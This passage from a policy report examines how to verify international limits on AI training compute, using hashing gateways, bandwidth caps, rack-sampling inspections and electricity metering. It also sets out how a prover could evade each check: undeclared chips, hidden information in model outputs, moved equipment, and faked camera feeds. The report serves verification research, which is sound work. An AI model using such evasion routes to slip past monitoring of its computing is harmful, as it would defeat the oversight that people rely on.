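The hashes commit the prover to what crossed the boundary, because it can't find different data with the same hash afterwards. The verifier also doesn't have to check everything. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

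P(detection) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching a prover that misreports 0.1% of its records, however much traffic there is. This assumes that every false record fails its check.

Fixed sets and caps require both sides to trust the same chips, which is hard for rival states. The gateway avoids this with optical splitters, simple components that copy the light in a fibre. The prover gets a copy of everything that goes to the verifier and can recompute the hashes. The verifier can likewise check that the prover's equipment hasn't altered the hashes. Existing data centres should also be able to install the gateway, whereas fixed sets and caps would probably have to wait for new chips.

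So far, the evidence that the gateway would work comes mostly from simulation and calculation. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 Mbit/s, but they estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs serving customers would send out 320 Gbit/s in the worst case, roughly 8,000 times as much. Other teams have built active wardens that handle 100 Gbit/s, and Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a fraction of one mid-range programmable chip could hash about 410 Gbit/s, which makes the gap less worrying. But they haven't yet tested the complete gateway in hardware.

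### How much help could still get through?

No boundary is perfectly tight, and low-communication training needs much less bandwidth than conventional training. Suppose two groups of chips train a model together, one on each side of the boundary. If the model has P parameters, each update uses b bits per parameter and the boundary lets through R bits per second, the shortest possible time between exchanges is:

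T = P × b / R

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, provide a realistic value for R. They tested bandwidth limits on two servers with two A100s each, to see whether a limit could block training but allow inference. In one comparison, training sent about 1 GB per second between the servers, and inference sent about 10 kB per second. Image generation peaked at 700 kB per second. They settled on a limit of 1 MB per second, or 8 Mbit/s.

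They also trained a model with 8 billion parameters using DiLoCo, the low-communication method, which cut the traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that the limit still works against DiLoCo, but whether it does depends on how long the prover can wait. At 1 MB per second, 100 GB would take about 28 hours. That would ruin a short experiment, but might be acceptable in a run that lasts for months.

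The gateway also can't completely rule out hidden information in a model's outputs, because reruns of the same request can differ slightly and the verifier must tolerate small deviations. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. For 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, the total is 40 Mbit/s. At the same rate per chip, the 3,000-chip site would leak 0.6 Mbit/s.

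The table compares these figures with two models from the earlier discussion of training. One has 100 billion parameters and 16-bit updates, and the other has 5 billion parameters and updates compressed to 4 bits.

| Boundary | Bandwidth left open | Time per exchange, 100 billion parameters | Time per exchange, 5 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 MB/s for each of 375 servers | 3 Gbit/s in total | 9 minutes | 7 seconds |
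| Gateway, 200,000 chips | 40 Mbit/s outwards | 11 hours | 8 minutes |
| 1 MB/s for the whole group | 8 Mbit/s | 2.3 days | 42 minutes |
| Gateway, 3,000 chips | 0.6 Mbit/s outwards | 31 days | 9 hours |

A limit on each server's outside traffic is far too loose if the servers can split the sending of an update between them. For 375 servers, the combined limit falls within the 2 to 5 Gbit/s that Google used to train a model across four regions. A fixed set or an adjustable cap therefore needs a limit on the whole group's outside traffic.

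With a group limit of 8 Mbit/s, two groups training the larger model could exchange updates only about 39 times in 90 days. At 10 seconds per step, they would train separately for 20,000 steps at a time, 40 times the interval in DiLoCo's main test. Outside help would probably be much less useful then, though nobody seems to have tested this at such a scale. The limit is hardly an obstacle for the smaller model, since an exchange takes 42 minutes, or about 250 steps. O'Gara and colleagues list the right bandwidth limit as an open question, and the answer will keep changing as low-communication methods improve.

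The gap in the gateway might be easier to close. If the prover logs enough detail about how it ran a model, a rerun can reproduce the output exactly, and the verifier no longer has to tolerate deviations. Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek has released software that does this for a frontier model, supposedly with little loss of speed. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a similar gateway that measures the gap directly. The better a permitted computation predicts the cluster's outputs, the less room those outputs have to carry anything else.

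Neither approach deals with data coming in. Cankaya and colleagues don't limit hidden messages in incoming traffic, because customers and developers can send almost anything. Their main aim is to stop the results of secret work from leaving, and incoming data matters less for that. But outside chips can also contribute to training by generating text for it. The gateway would record the text as it arrived, but the hash wouldn't show how much computing went into producing it. Petrie and colleagues recognise a similar problem in their design and suggest requiring developers to keep verifiable records of their training data for inspection.

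### Undeclared chips inside the boundary

Suppose the 250 undeclared chips are in the same building as the declared 3,000. With a fixed set or an adjustable cap, they are still outside the boundary, because the declared chips won't exchange data with them at full speed. If the verifier relies on a gateway instead, the undeclared chips are inside the boundary and can join the training job over the building's internal network, where none of their traffic reaches the gateway.

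Cankaya and colleagues say that preventing undeclared computing resources is outside the scope of their work, and they assume that someone else monitors the building to ensure it has no other link to the outside. Their method for detecting secret work on the declared chips depends on these assumptions. They argue that if enough of the declared work passes their checks, the cluster can't have had time or capacity for anything else. This is the same subtraction as before, U ≤ K − W, and it works only if the verifier knows the cluster's total capacity, including any undeclared chips.

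A prover running a separate secret job would also have to get the results out of the building. At 0.6 Mbit/s, a 1 TB model would take about five months to leave, but at a site with 200,000 chips it would take less than three days. A short answer to a research question could leave almost immediately from either site. Cankaya and colleagues accept that the gateway can't stop such small messages, and say the verifier would need other checks on how the prover uses its chips. If the extra chips helped train the declared model instead, the prover has nothing to smuggle out, because the model can leave openly.

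Monitoring the internal network would help. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that devices for copying traffic would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price if installed at its outer boundary, and about 0.2% to 1.5% if installed inside. The internal links carry so much data that the verifier would probably have to record only random samples. Copper cables within racks are particularly difficult to monitor, and devices for them would need at least a year of preparation before manufacturing could begin.

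Internal monitoring would also need a complete list of connections, since every path that matters must pass through at least one monitoring point. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's system has the same requirement, because the prover installs the monitoring software and must attest that it covers every link between servers. That claim may be easier to check than one about every chip the prover owns, but checking it still requires someone to search the building.

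### Repairs, multiple sites and secrets

Large clusters break down often enough that a permanently fixed set of chips would be impractical. Cankaya and colleagues use data from Meta's training of Llama 3, in which 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, the 3,000-chip site would have about 130 interruptions during its 90-day run. Not all would require a new chip, but each replacement would change the membership list. To keep the total from growing, the system would have to cancel the old chip's authorisation before admitting the new one. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how to do this securely. A gateway needs no such list, which makes repairs simpler, but it can't distinguish a replacement from an addition.

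Developers also want to train models across several sites, which a fixed set with slow outside links would rule out by design. An adjustable cap could include chips at two sites if the authority approved them and the traffic between the sites stayed encrypted. With gateways, the verifier would have to check the model updates that pass between the sites. Recording the updates looks manageable, since Google's links carried only a few gigabits per second. Checking them is harder, because the verifier would have to repeat the training behind each update it selected. If that training took 500 steps at 10 seconds each, repeating it would occupy a cluster as fast as the original for 83 minutes, whereas rerunning one customer's request takes very little computing.

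Chip-level controls have an advantage in confidentiality. Petrie and colleagues' chips could enforce a maximum group size without reporting anything to a regulator or even connecting to the internet. But both sides must trust the secure processor and its enclosure. Petrie and colleagues propose open designs and physical scans of randomly selected chips, but they don't know how hard it would be for a state to defeat the enclosure.

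A verifier could recover short outputs from the gateway's hashes by guessing an output, hashing the guess and looking for a match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could recover a plausible sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month, so they recommend hashing longer pieces of traffic. The prover must also store the original data for as long as the verifier may ask for it. In their worst case, a site with 100,000 GPUs would accumulate 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost, but the prover would have to protect a complete archive of its customers' conversations.

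## What could physical inspection establish?

Gateways, network taps and attested lists of links all require somebody to search the building. Inspectors can examine equipment that sends no messages, but what they can conclude depends on how they choose where to look.

Inspectors can start with the prover's own list. Suppose they pick 300 of the 3,000 declared serial numbers at random and find every chip. If 30 of the listed chips were missing, a sample of this size would include at least one of them 96% of the time, so the result is good evidence that the list is correct. But even checking all 3,000 entries wouldn't show that the list is complete, because inspectors would only be looking for chips that are on it.

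Several proposals share this limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors confirm the presence of a random sample of the expected chips. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) acknowledge in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that inspectors can only confirm chips they have a record of. They also suggest asking owners to send particular chips to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours, but this too tests only known chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues explain in *Verification for International AI Governance* that verifiers usually start from declarations because these make a limited number of concrete claims. Checking the list can still help find omissions, since a chip missing from its listed site may be at another site undeclared.

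### Sampling racks instead of chips

A prover can easily leave a chip off an inventory, so to test whether the inventory is complete, inspectors must sample the places where a chip could be, such as rooms, racks and cable routes. The prover would struggle to hide a room in a building that inspectors can measure.

Assume that each rack holds four servers with eight chips each. The 3,000 declared chips then fill about 94 racks, and 250 undeclared chips fill about eight more. If there are R racks, h of them hold undeclared chips and inspectors open n at random, the chance of missing all the undeclared chips is:

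P(miss) = (R − h choose n) / (R choose n) ≈ (1 − n/R)^h

Here "a choose b" is the number of ways to pick b racks from a total of a. If inspectors open 25 of the 102 racks, they miss all eight about 10% of the time, and if they open 50, they miss all eight about 0.3% of the time. The chance of missing all eight falls quickly because inspectors need to find only one.

The probability that a site is honest after a clean sample of 25 depends partly on what the verifier believed beforehand, so a clean sample doesn't mean that the probability is 90%. If the verifier thought there was a one-in-five chance of eight hidden racks, a clean sample would lower that chance to about 2%, and if it thought the chance was one in two, to about 9%.

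The calculation assumes that inspectors can open any rack, that nothing moves while they work, and that they can recognise an accelerator. If the eight racks are in a room that inspectors can't enter, opening the other 94 reveals nothing about them. Equipment could also be moved during the inspection. In Iraq in 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported that material left a site after the chief inspector had ordered that nothing should move. Because somebody was watching, there were photographs, which supported a strong suspicion that the material came from a secret uranium programme. At a data centre, inspectors would need people at the exits before they opened the first rack.

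The weakest assumption may be that inspectors will recognise a hidden rack when they open it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that AI chips are hard to distinguish from other computers at a distance, so inspectors may have to open the servers as well as the racks. The table shows the chance that inspectors miss every hidden rack if they recognise only half of those they open. It also shows the chance if the prover replaces all eight racks of H100s with a single rack of 72 faster chips.

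| Racks opened | Eight hidden racks, all recognisable | Eight hidden racks, half recognised | One hidden rack of faster chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 10% | 35% | 74% |
| 50 | 0.3% | 10% | 47% |
| 75 | 0.001% | 2% | 21% |
| All | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |

So inspectors should probably open every rack at a site with about 100. Sampling is more useful at a site with 100,000 H100s, which would fill 3,125 racks. If the prover added 8% there too, or 250 racks, inspectors who opened 50 racks at random would miss all the added ones about 2% of the time.

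Sampling works poorly when hidden racks are a tiny share of the total. If the eight racks stood among 992 ordinary ones, inspectors who opened 50 at random would miss all eight about two-thirds of the time. This is a practical argument for the rule in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that would move unrelated computers out of AI facilities.

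### From the floor plan to the generators

An inspection would begin with documents. Avellar and Grunewald would have the company send its inventory, a map of the racks, shipping and receiving records, and the names of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. The inspectors would then compare the floor plans with the building. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing the IAEA's practice of checking a facility's design, including during construction, to make sure it has no hidden rooms or piping. In an existing data centre, inspectors could measure the rooms and check whether they add up to the size of the building. They would have to measure carefully, because a hidden room of only about 20 square metres could hold eight racks with space to work around them.

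Inspectors then open the racks they have chosen, count the accelerators, compare serial numbers with the inventory and photograph what they find. They should examine racks labelled as storage or networking on the map as carefully as those labelled as AI servers.

Inspectors can't rely on serial numbers alone. A 2026 US indictment alleges that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China, and that the scheme included deceiving inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should verify the identity of the staff they meet, examine labels for tampering and confirm that the equipment works. They suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and attestation from a running chip as confirmation. Attestation lets inspectors identify the declared chips quickly and spend their time on everything else.

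The inspectors can then follow each cable from the switches and electrical distribution boards to check that it ends at a device on the rack map. Hidden chips need electricity, and they need a network connection to help with the declared training job. One switch or board serves many servers, so inspectors may be able to check every board even at a site with too many racks to open. Network cables won't lead them to chips that run a separate job on their own network, but power cables still could.

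A meter reading can put an upper limit on the number of chips only if all the electricity passes through a meter, so inspectors would also need to search for generators and other private supplies. Data centres normally have backup generators, so finding one is weak evidence of hidden servers. But the 32 hidden servers would draw about 320 kW at full load, at 10 kW each, and running them on diesel for 90 days would take nearly 190,000 litres, assuming 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour. Inspectors could check delivery records for that much fuel and compare the records with the generators' running hours.

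Experts disagree about how useful such inspections are. Avellar and Grunewald rate them as highly effective, and Ansari considers them ready to use now, though labour-intensive. Baker and colleagues treat cameras, searches for hidden clusters and checks of building layouts only as supplements to other methods, because they consider each too narrow or clearly possible to circumvent. The experts disagree partly because they ask different questions. Avellar and Grunewald mainly want to know whether exported chips are where they should be, whereas Baker and colleagues worry about a state hiding clusters at undeclared sites. For one known building that inspectors can search freely, the rack calculation supports the more optimistic view.

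### Keeping the result valid

Even a perfect search establishes an upper bound only for the day of the visit. The declared 90-day run leaves room for about 22,300 chip-days of extra computing before it reaches 10^25 FLOP. The prover could use up that margin with 248 extra chips for the whole period, 743 for 30 days or about 2,230 for ten days. A surprise visit every month would therefore leave gaps long enough for the prover to use up the margin, if it could bring in enough chips between visits.

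Seals can cover some of the time between inspections. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) points to the IAEA's seals for nuclear material, each of which has a unique identifier and shows whether anyone has opened it. Inspectors at a data centre could seal empty rack positions, spare network ports and unused power connections, so that adding a server would require breaking a seal.

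Legitimate repairs would break some seals, though perhaps not very often. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at a US supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of the chips each year. At that rate, staff at the 3,000-chip site would replace about 14 a year, or three or four during the run. Work on cables, fans and network cards would add to the number of repairs. For each repair, the verifier would need a record of what came out and what went in, or inspectors would have to search that part of the site again.

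Cameras can provide part of that record. Baker and colleagues note that data centres already have security cameras, but a verifier could trust them only if any tampering would leave signs. Avellar and Grunewald propose placing each camera in view of at least one other, and giving it a cryptographic identity so that the verifier knows where the footage came from. They are particularly concerned about AI-generated video replacing a live feed. One possible defence, used at nuclear facilities, is to have laser scanners monitor the space around guarded objects alongside the cameras, so that an attacker would have to fool two kinds of sensor at once.

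Watching the entrances may be easier than watching every rack, because an eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kg and the prover would have to bring in 31 of them to break the limit. Rivals have also agreed to permanent monitoring before. According to Wasil and colleagues, START I, an arms-reduction treaty from the end of the Cold War, provided for continuous monitoring of specific facilities.

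### What inspectors are allowed to see

Inspectors who can count chips can also learn other things, so operators have good reasons to object to inspections. Harack and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between transparency and security. Saddam Hussein, for example, obstructed UN inspectors because he feared that information about his security services would help foreign powers attack his regime. An AI company would worry about exposing its models, its customers' data and the design of its cluster, and a government might not want a rival to know where its military chips are.

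Arms-control agreements often protect secrets during inspections through managed access, in which the two sides agree on limits that still let inspectors answer their question. In a data centre, the operator could cover screens, set the inspectors' route, ban personal devices and review photographs before they leave the site. Baker and colleagues note that representatives of the inspected side have accompanied nuclear inspectors continuously for decades. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving inspectors enough access to rule out an unauthorised training run without revealing exactly what the chips are working on.

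Physical inspection is well suited to counting chips, since inspectors can do it without reading the chips' memory. The location of a site may be harder to keep secret, but Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

If the operator wants to keep a whole room closed, the verifier must assume, to be safe, that it is full of chips. At the 3,000-chip site, a closed room with space for eight racks of H100s could hold 256 chips, enough to break the limit. A site that declares fewer chips can keep more space closed. With only 1,080 declared, it could close a room with space for 67 such racks and still be within the limit. If a full room would break the limit, the operator could offer other evidence about the room, such as showing that no large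 power cable enters it.

### The nuclear record

The IAEA has dealt with incomplete declarations for decades, and its best-known failure came from concentrating on what a state had declared. Before 1991 it checked the nuclear material and facilities that Iraq declared under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Thome (1992), a former member of the agency's Iraq team, writes that the agency knew only what it learned from inspecting the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. A British minister told Parliament that those inspections hadn't indicated any significant diversion of material (Hansard, 1991).

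Iraq was nevertheless running a secret weapons programme. *Timeline Iraq* (Baute, 2004) says that most of the secret work took place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha itself. Baute, who directed the IAEA's Iraq office, blames a system that verified declarations without checking whether a state was hiding anything else. The AI equivalent would be inspectors counting the declared racks twice a year while another cluster ran in the next building.

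After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far greater powers in Iraq, and they uncovered most of the programme. The lessons led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives the IAEA broader access and more information in states that accept it. Baker finds no known major failure of this stronger system, whereas the earlier one repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. However, few states are known to have tried to cheat under the stronger rules, so the record is some evidence that they work, but not much.

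Iraq is also an example of inspectors reaching a correct negative conclusion. By March 2003 they had carried out 247 inspections at 147 sites and found no evidence that the nuclear programme had resumed. Baute reports that the US-led search after the invasion found nothing to contradict them. But the inspectors had years of documents and databases, information from other governments, and wide powers to search. One visit to a data centre would not justify the same confidence.

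South Africa is a closer parallel, because the IAEA's members specifically asked the agency to verify that the country's inventory was complete. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reports that the team visited every place it asked to see, including a military site in the Kalahari that the agency had identified itself. The inspectors took environmental samples, compared the declared uranium with operating records, some from the mid-1970s, and used records of one enrichment plant's electricity consumption.

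The evidence had gaps. The figures for uranium-235 didn't quite balance at either enrichment plant, which the inspectors thought might be due to poor past measurements. South Africa also kept the names of some foreign suppliers confidential, so the inspectors never saw the shipping documents. They concluded that they had found "no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete.

Six months later, President de Klerk announced that South Africa had built and destroyed seven nuclear devices. The country had secretly dismantled them by 1991, according to SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm peace research institute. The announcement didn't show that the uranium inventory was wrong, but it led the IAEA to add weapons experts to its team and investigate the former weapons programme, according to *在南非的核查* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995). The strength of a "no evidence" finding depends on how thorough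 the search was. At a data centre, inspectors could quantify this by reporting how many racks they opened and how likely they were to miss a violation of a given size.

Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia declared the numbers, types and locations of their weapons. Baker explains that each side then checked the other's declarations with satellites and inspections. Wasil and colleagues report that the treaty provided for 18 inspections a year, which covered such things as the number of re-entry vehicles, which carry the warheads, on deployed missiles. With so few inspections, each side could test only a sample of what the other had declared, and both relied on other intelligence to find undeclared weapons.

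### Where chips differ from uranium

The draft superintelligence agreement notes that large data centres have distinctive racks and cooling equipment, which inspectors can identify once inside. But a few racks in a corner of an existing site would be much less conspicuous.

Nuclear material also has physical properties that chips lack. Baker points out that uranium and plutonium are relatively rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. Baute describes analyzing particles from surfaces as one of the most effective tools in nuclear verification. If someone removes a server before inspectors arrive, surface samples won't reveal how many operations it performed.

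A training run can also be much shorter than a weapons programme. With two visits a year, as at Tuwaitha, a 90-day run on undeclared chips could start and finish between inspections. The verifier would then have to rely on the seals and cameras to show that the chips had ever been there.

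## How well does metered electricity limit the number of chips?

An electricity meter keeps recording between inspections, and a chip can't work through a 90-day run without drawing power. Chips that never answer a verifier's challenge still add to the reading. If inspectors have established that all of a site's electricity passes through the meter, the reading therefore puts an upper limit on the number of chips running there:

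N ≤ (P_site − P_other) / p

Here P_site is the metered power, P_other is the least power that cooling and other equipment could be using, and p is the least power at which a useful chip can run, including its share of the server around it. To be safe, the verifier must choose low values for P_other and p, because hidden chips could be using any power that the legitimate equipment doesn't need.

### Electricity at the 3,000-chip site

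NVIDIA rates a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kW, so the site's 375 servers are rated at 3.8 MW in total. Cooling and losses in the power equipment add to this. Operators measure this overhead by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total power divided by the power of its computing equipment. With a PUE of 1.2, the site would need about 4.6 MW.

Even if the verifier knows everything else exactly, overestimating the declared chips' power draw by 10% would leave enough electricity to run another 300 undeclared chips, more than the 248 needed to take the 90-day run over 10^25 FLOP.

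The server's rating is much too rough an estimate of its actual power draw. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combines measurements from Brookhaven National Laboratory with published benchmark results for servers of this kind. The Brookhaven server drew 1.8 kW when idle and 8.4 kW in a stress test. The highest average draw for any training job was 7.79 kW, or 76% of the rating. At that level the whole site would draw 3.5 MW, so a verifier who expected 4.6 MW could overlook about 930 extra chips.

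Newkirk and colleagues also built a model that predicts a server's power draw from the amount of computing in each training step. Its average error was about 11%, compared with 27% to 37% for estimates based on power ratings. An 11% error on 3,000 chips is still 330 chips.

A verifier could probably do better by running the declared job on a few trusted servers and measuring their power. In *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training*, Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues (2026) trained language models on H200s, a later version of the H100, and found that the chips' total power typically varied by only 0.4% between runs with the same settings. Most of the uncertainty therefore seems to come from not knowing the job and the settings. Baker and colleagues say that predicting a cluster's power from a description of its work is an open research problem.

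### How little power can a chip use?

*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports the power draw of H100s at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado. Each chip drew 72.5 W when idle and 696 W in a stress test, close to its 700 W rating. Power draw also varied widely within a single job, ranging from 12 to 48 kW for 64 H100s and their servers' main processors while the chips trained an image model. A single reading is therefore weak evidence of the number of chips, and the verifier would need averages over a longer period.

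Operators can also set chips to use less power, and many have ordinary reasons to do so, such as a limited grid connection. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) ran large matrix multiplications on H100s with power limits from 200 to 700 W. Between 500 and 700 W, each additional 100 W made the chips about 10% faster. A chip limited to 500 W instead of 700 W uses 29% less power but loses only about 17% of its speed.

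At the example site, the parts of each server other than the chips need roughly 2.2 kW during training. If that stays the same, the power that runs 3,000 chips at 700 W could run about 3,780 at 500 W. Total computing would increase much less than the number of chips, if at all. In the runs by Colangelo and colleagues, a 1% loss of training speed typically saved 1.27% of chip power for models that use all their parameters on every token. At that rate, the 3,780 slower chips would do slightly less work than the original 3,000, because each additional server also needs power for its other parts. Other kinds of model lost less speed, so the operator could gain some computing when training those.

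The practical minimum power per chip depends on the chip and the task. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports that limiting NVIDIA's Blackwell cards to 400 W did not slow them on a reasoning task, while limiting them to 300 W made them 3.1 times slower. For the H100, a cautious verifier might assume 350 W per chip. This includes 200 W for the chip itself, the lowest setting that Ujeniya's team tested, and about 150 W for its share of the server's other parts when they are almost idle.

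Even with fixed settings, a chip's power draw isn't fully predictable. Ujeniya and colleagues found that filling the matrices with constant instead of random numbers could change it by up to 100 W. One of their H200s also consistently used about 10% more power for its memory than the others.

Newer chips need more power each:

| Chip and machine | Power per chip, including its share of the machine |
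| --- | --- |
| H100, eight-chip server | 0.97 kW in the most demanding training job; 1.28 kW rated |
| B300 (Blackwell), eight-chip server | 1.8 kW |
| Rubin, eight-chip server | About 3 kW |
| Rubin, 72-chip rack | 2.6 to 3.2 kW |

The B300 figure comes from NVIDIA's specification of 14.5 kW per server. For Rubin, *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, by the server maker 2CRSi, gives about 24 kW per server, and Hashrate Index gives 190 or 230 kW per rack, depending on the rack's power setting. Specifications can also change late. *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*, from Tom's Hardware, describes an increase in the Rubin chip's power rating from 1.8 to 2.3 kW.

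A given meter reading therefore allows fewer Rubin chips than H100s, but those chips can do more computation. NVIDIA claims that its Rubin rack can train a model with a quarter as many chips as Blackwell needs. If that holds for the B300, Rubin would use less than half as much electricity as the B300 for the same training. So a verifier who wants a limit in H100-equivalents has to assume that the prover has the most efficient chips it could have obtained. At the example site, a single hidden Rubin rack would draw slightly less power than the 31 hidden H100 servers it could replace.

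### Cooling and other equipment

PUE differs a lot between sites. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found an average of 1.52, though 23% of respondents worked at sites below 1.3. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) reports an average of 1.36 when larger sites are given more weight. A verifier who relies on an industry average could underestimate the number of chips at an efficient site, which can run more of them on the same supply.

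The overhead at one site also changes with the weather. According to *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), the PUE of systems that use outside air for cooling ranges from 1.05 to 1.4, depending on the conditions. *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers* (Ren, Islam and Wierman, 2026) simulates an efficient liquid-cooled site in Virginia and in Texas. The annual PUE was below 1.05, but the PUE in the hottest hours often exceeded 1.15. If the example site ran at 1.15 on a hot afternoon and 1.05 on a cool night, the power it used in the afternoon could run 286 more chips at night. The verifier can largely correct for this by comparing the reading with the weather or by metering the cooling separately.

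PUE also misses changes inside the servers. Ko, Sur and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus*, simulated a switch from air cooling to liquid cooling with warm water. The PUE fell from 1.43 to 1.25, which on its own would save about 13% of the site's energy, but the total fell by 37.9%. The servers' consumption must have fallen too, perhaps because their internal fans, which count as computing equipment, used less power. Warmer coolant raises a server's power by about 0.28% per degree Celsius, according to an estimate in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026), so a 10-degree change would alter the example site's load by as much as 84 chips use.

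Ordinary computers can create even more uncertainty. The laboratory where Vercellino's team worked has 156 servers with H100s and 2,314 without any GPUs. If each of those 2,314 had two processors like the ones in the GPU servers, the processors alone could draw from 0.3 MW when idle to 1.6 MW under stress. The difference would power about 1,300 H100s. This is another reason to move unrelated computers out of a declared AI site, or at least to give them their own meter.

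Suppose the example site contains no unrelated computers and the meter reads 3.5 MW. The table shows how many H100s could be running, depending on what the verifier can establish about the chips and the cooling.

| Least power per chip, including its share of the server | PUE known to be 1.2 | PUE possibly as low as 1.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 974 W (full-power training) | 3,000 | 3,430 |
| 774 W (chips limited to 500 W) | 3,780 | 4,310 |
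| 350 W (chips limited to 200 W) | 8,350 | 9,540 |

A single meter can't show that this site has fewer than 3,248 chips, but it would be much more useful at a site that declares only 1,080. Even with the most cautious assumptions, the limit there would be about 3,430 chips, and chips on such a low power setting would be too slow to reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. The test is easier still at a warehouse that supposedly contains no AI chips. Running 3,248 H100s would take at least 1.1 MW before any cooling, so a power supply much smaller than that would rule them out. That threshold would have to be lower if the owner might have newer chips.

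### Where to put the meters

A meter at the grid connection is the cheapest and least intrusive option, because the electricity company has usually installed one already. Its readings include the electricity used by every chip on that supply, declared or not. Wasil and colleagues propose using such readings to look for unauthorised data centres, but warn that the readings may be precise enough to detect only large violations.

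AI chips also have their own power sensors. Vercellino and colleagues cite an error of about 5% for NVIDIA's, although Kimpson and colleagues found no published accuracy for the A100's energy counter. *PowerSensor3* (2025) says NVIDIA's sensors give about ten new values a second. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) describes earlier research showing that the sensors on recent NVIDIA chips may measure only about a quarter of the running time, so energy totals can be too low.

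More seriously, the operator controls the software that reads these sensors and could report false values. Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) by clamping their own probe around the power cables of an H200. They could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings. But the probe responds only to changes in current, so it can't measure the average power that the chip-count formula needs. Using it would also require physical access and probably constant monitoring on site. Operators may object to a device that shows what kind of work each chip is doing, when average power over longer periods would be enough for a count.

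Rack meters are a reasonable compromise. Accurate instruments exist. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) describes a laboratory meter on an H100 server's power supplies with an error of 0.07% of the reading plus 0.04% of the measuring range. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) cautions that external meters need dedicated equipment and don't scale easily to large clusters. However, the example site has only 94 racks to meter, compared with 3,000 chips.

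| Meter | Number at the example site | Accuracy | Reveals to the verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid connection | One or a few | Good for the total, but no breakdown | The site's total use |
| Rack | 94 | Potentially well under 1% | How busy each rack is |
| Chip's own sensor | 3,000, already built in | About 5%, if the operator is honest | How busy each chip is |
| External probe on a chip | 3,000 | No average power from the probe tested | The type of work on each chip |

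Like attestation reports, meters on declared racks or chips miss undeclared equipment elsewhere. The grid meter covers it, so the verifier should combine them. If U is the number of undeclared chips outside the metered racks:

U ≤ (P_site − P_racks − P_cooling + measurement error) / p

This subtraction removes most of the uncertainty about the declared chips' work, because the verifier measures their power instead of predicting it. Suppose the meters on the grid connection, the racks and the cooling are each accurate to within 0.5%. At worst, their errors add up to about 35 kW, enough to run 100 hidden chips at 350 W each. The limit would then be 3,100 chips, comfortably below 3,248.

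Real sites also lose some power in transformers and backup supplies. The verifier would have to measure these losses, because each 1% of the site's power that it can't attribute to them would leave room for another 100 chips at the low setting. Undeclared servers could also be inside the metered racks, where the subtraction would count them as declared load. But a fifth server in a rack of four would raise the rack's draw by about a quarter. Replacing the servers with newer models would also be noticeable, since four H100 servers draw about 31 kW in training, whereas NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* gives about 56 kW for a rack of four B300 servers. Seals on the racks would reveal changes too small to notice in the power draw.

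Baker and colleagues see an advantage in power meters because operators could add them to existing data centres without replacing any chips. But someone would still have to make and install meters that both sides trust.

### Capacity, peak power and energy

A site's contracted capacity is the most power it may take from the grid. A verifier can learn it before the first server arrives, and it limits what the site can run for as long as the connection stays the same. Ren and colleagues point out that this limit often constrains data centres more tightly than their annual energy use does. But operators usually contract for more power than they normally expect to use, to allow for hot weather and for equipment running at its full rating. If the example site has contracted for 4.6 MW, it could train on about 3,930 H100s at the measured draw and a PUE of 1.2.

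Dividing the capacity by the chips' rated power would also be a mistake because large cloud companies provide less power than their machines' combined rating and slow the machines down during rare peaks, as *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) notes. Vercellino and colleagues describe earlier research in which this approach let clusters that answer users' requests fit about 30% more capacity into the same power supply. Training clusters had much less room for this because their chips tend to reach peak power together.

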